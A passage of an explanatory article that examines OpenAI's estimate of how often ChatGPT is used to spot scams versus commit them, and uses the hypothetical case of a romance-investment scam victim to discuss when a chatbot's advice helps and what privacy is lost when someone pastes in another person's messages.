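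OpenAI also placed translation in a "gray zone", where a request may be innocent or abusive depending on context. If its systems recognised only half of the scam use, an estimated ratio of three to one would really be 1.5 to one. To test the estimate, outside researchers would need a random sample of conversations, OpenAI's definitions and the error rate of its classifiers. Sharing those conversations would also create a privacy problem.

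The estimate could also mean a lot of misuse. If "millions" means at least two million and both figures count the same thing, a ratio of no more than three to one implies that ChatGPT is used for scams at least about 670,000 times a month.

The ratio also doesn't show how good the advice was. OpenAI found examples of ChatGPT correctly identifying each of the scam operations in the report, but it didn't publish how often the model reassured someone who was being deceived. Its illustration shows an investigator submitting a text message from a fake TikTok recruiter, which is far easier to recognise as a scam than Elena's good-morning messages. If Martin asks in the second month, a chatbot has little evidence to judge from. If he asks when the trading site demands $48,000 in tax, the answer should be obvious, but he has already lost his savings. The best time to ask is just before his first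 deposit, because Elena has recommended the site by then and he hasn't lost any money.

Like the worker, he also decides what to tell the chatbot. A man in love may not mention the trading site because he thinks the question is whether Elena loves him. A useful adviser would ask whether he and Elena have met, who suggested the investment and whether he found the site himself.

Martin's question also raises a privacy problem, because he is sharing someone else's messages. If Elena were a real furniture importer, what she told him in confidence would end up in his ChatGPT account without her knowledge, much as what he told her ended up in the worker's. He could write that a woman he has never met wants him to invest through a site she recommended, and ask what to check before he sends any money, instead of pasting in three months of conversation. That is enough for a sensible warning, and it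 reveals almost nothing about either of them.
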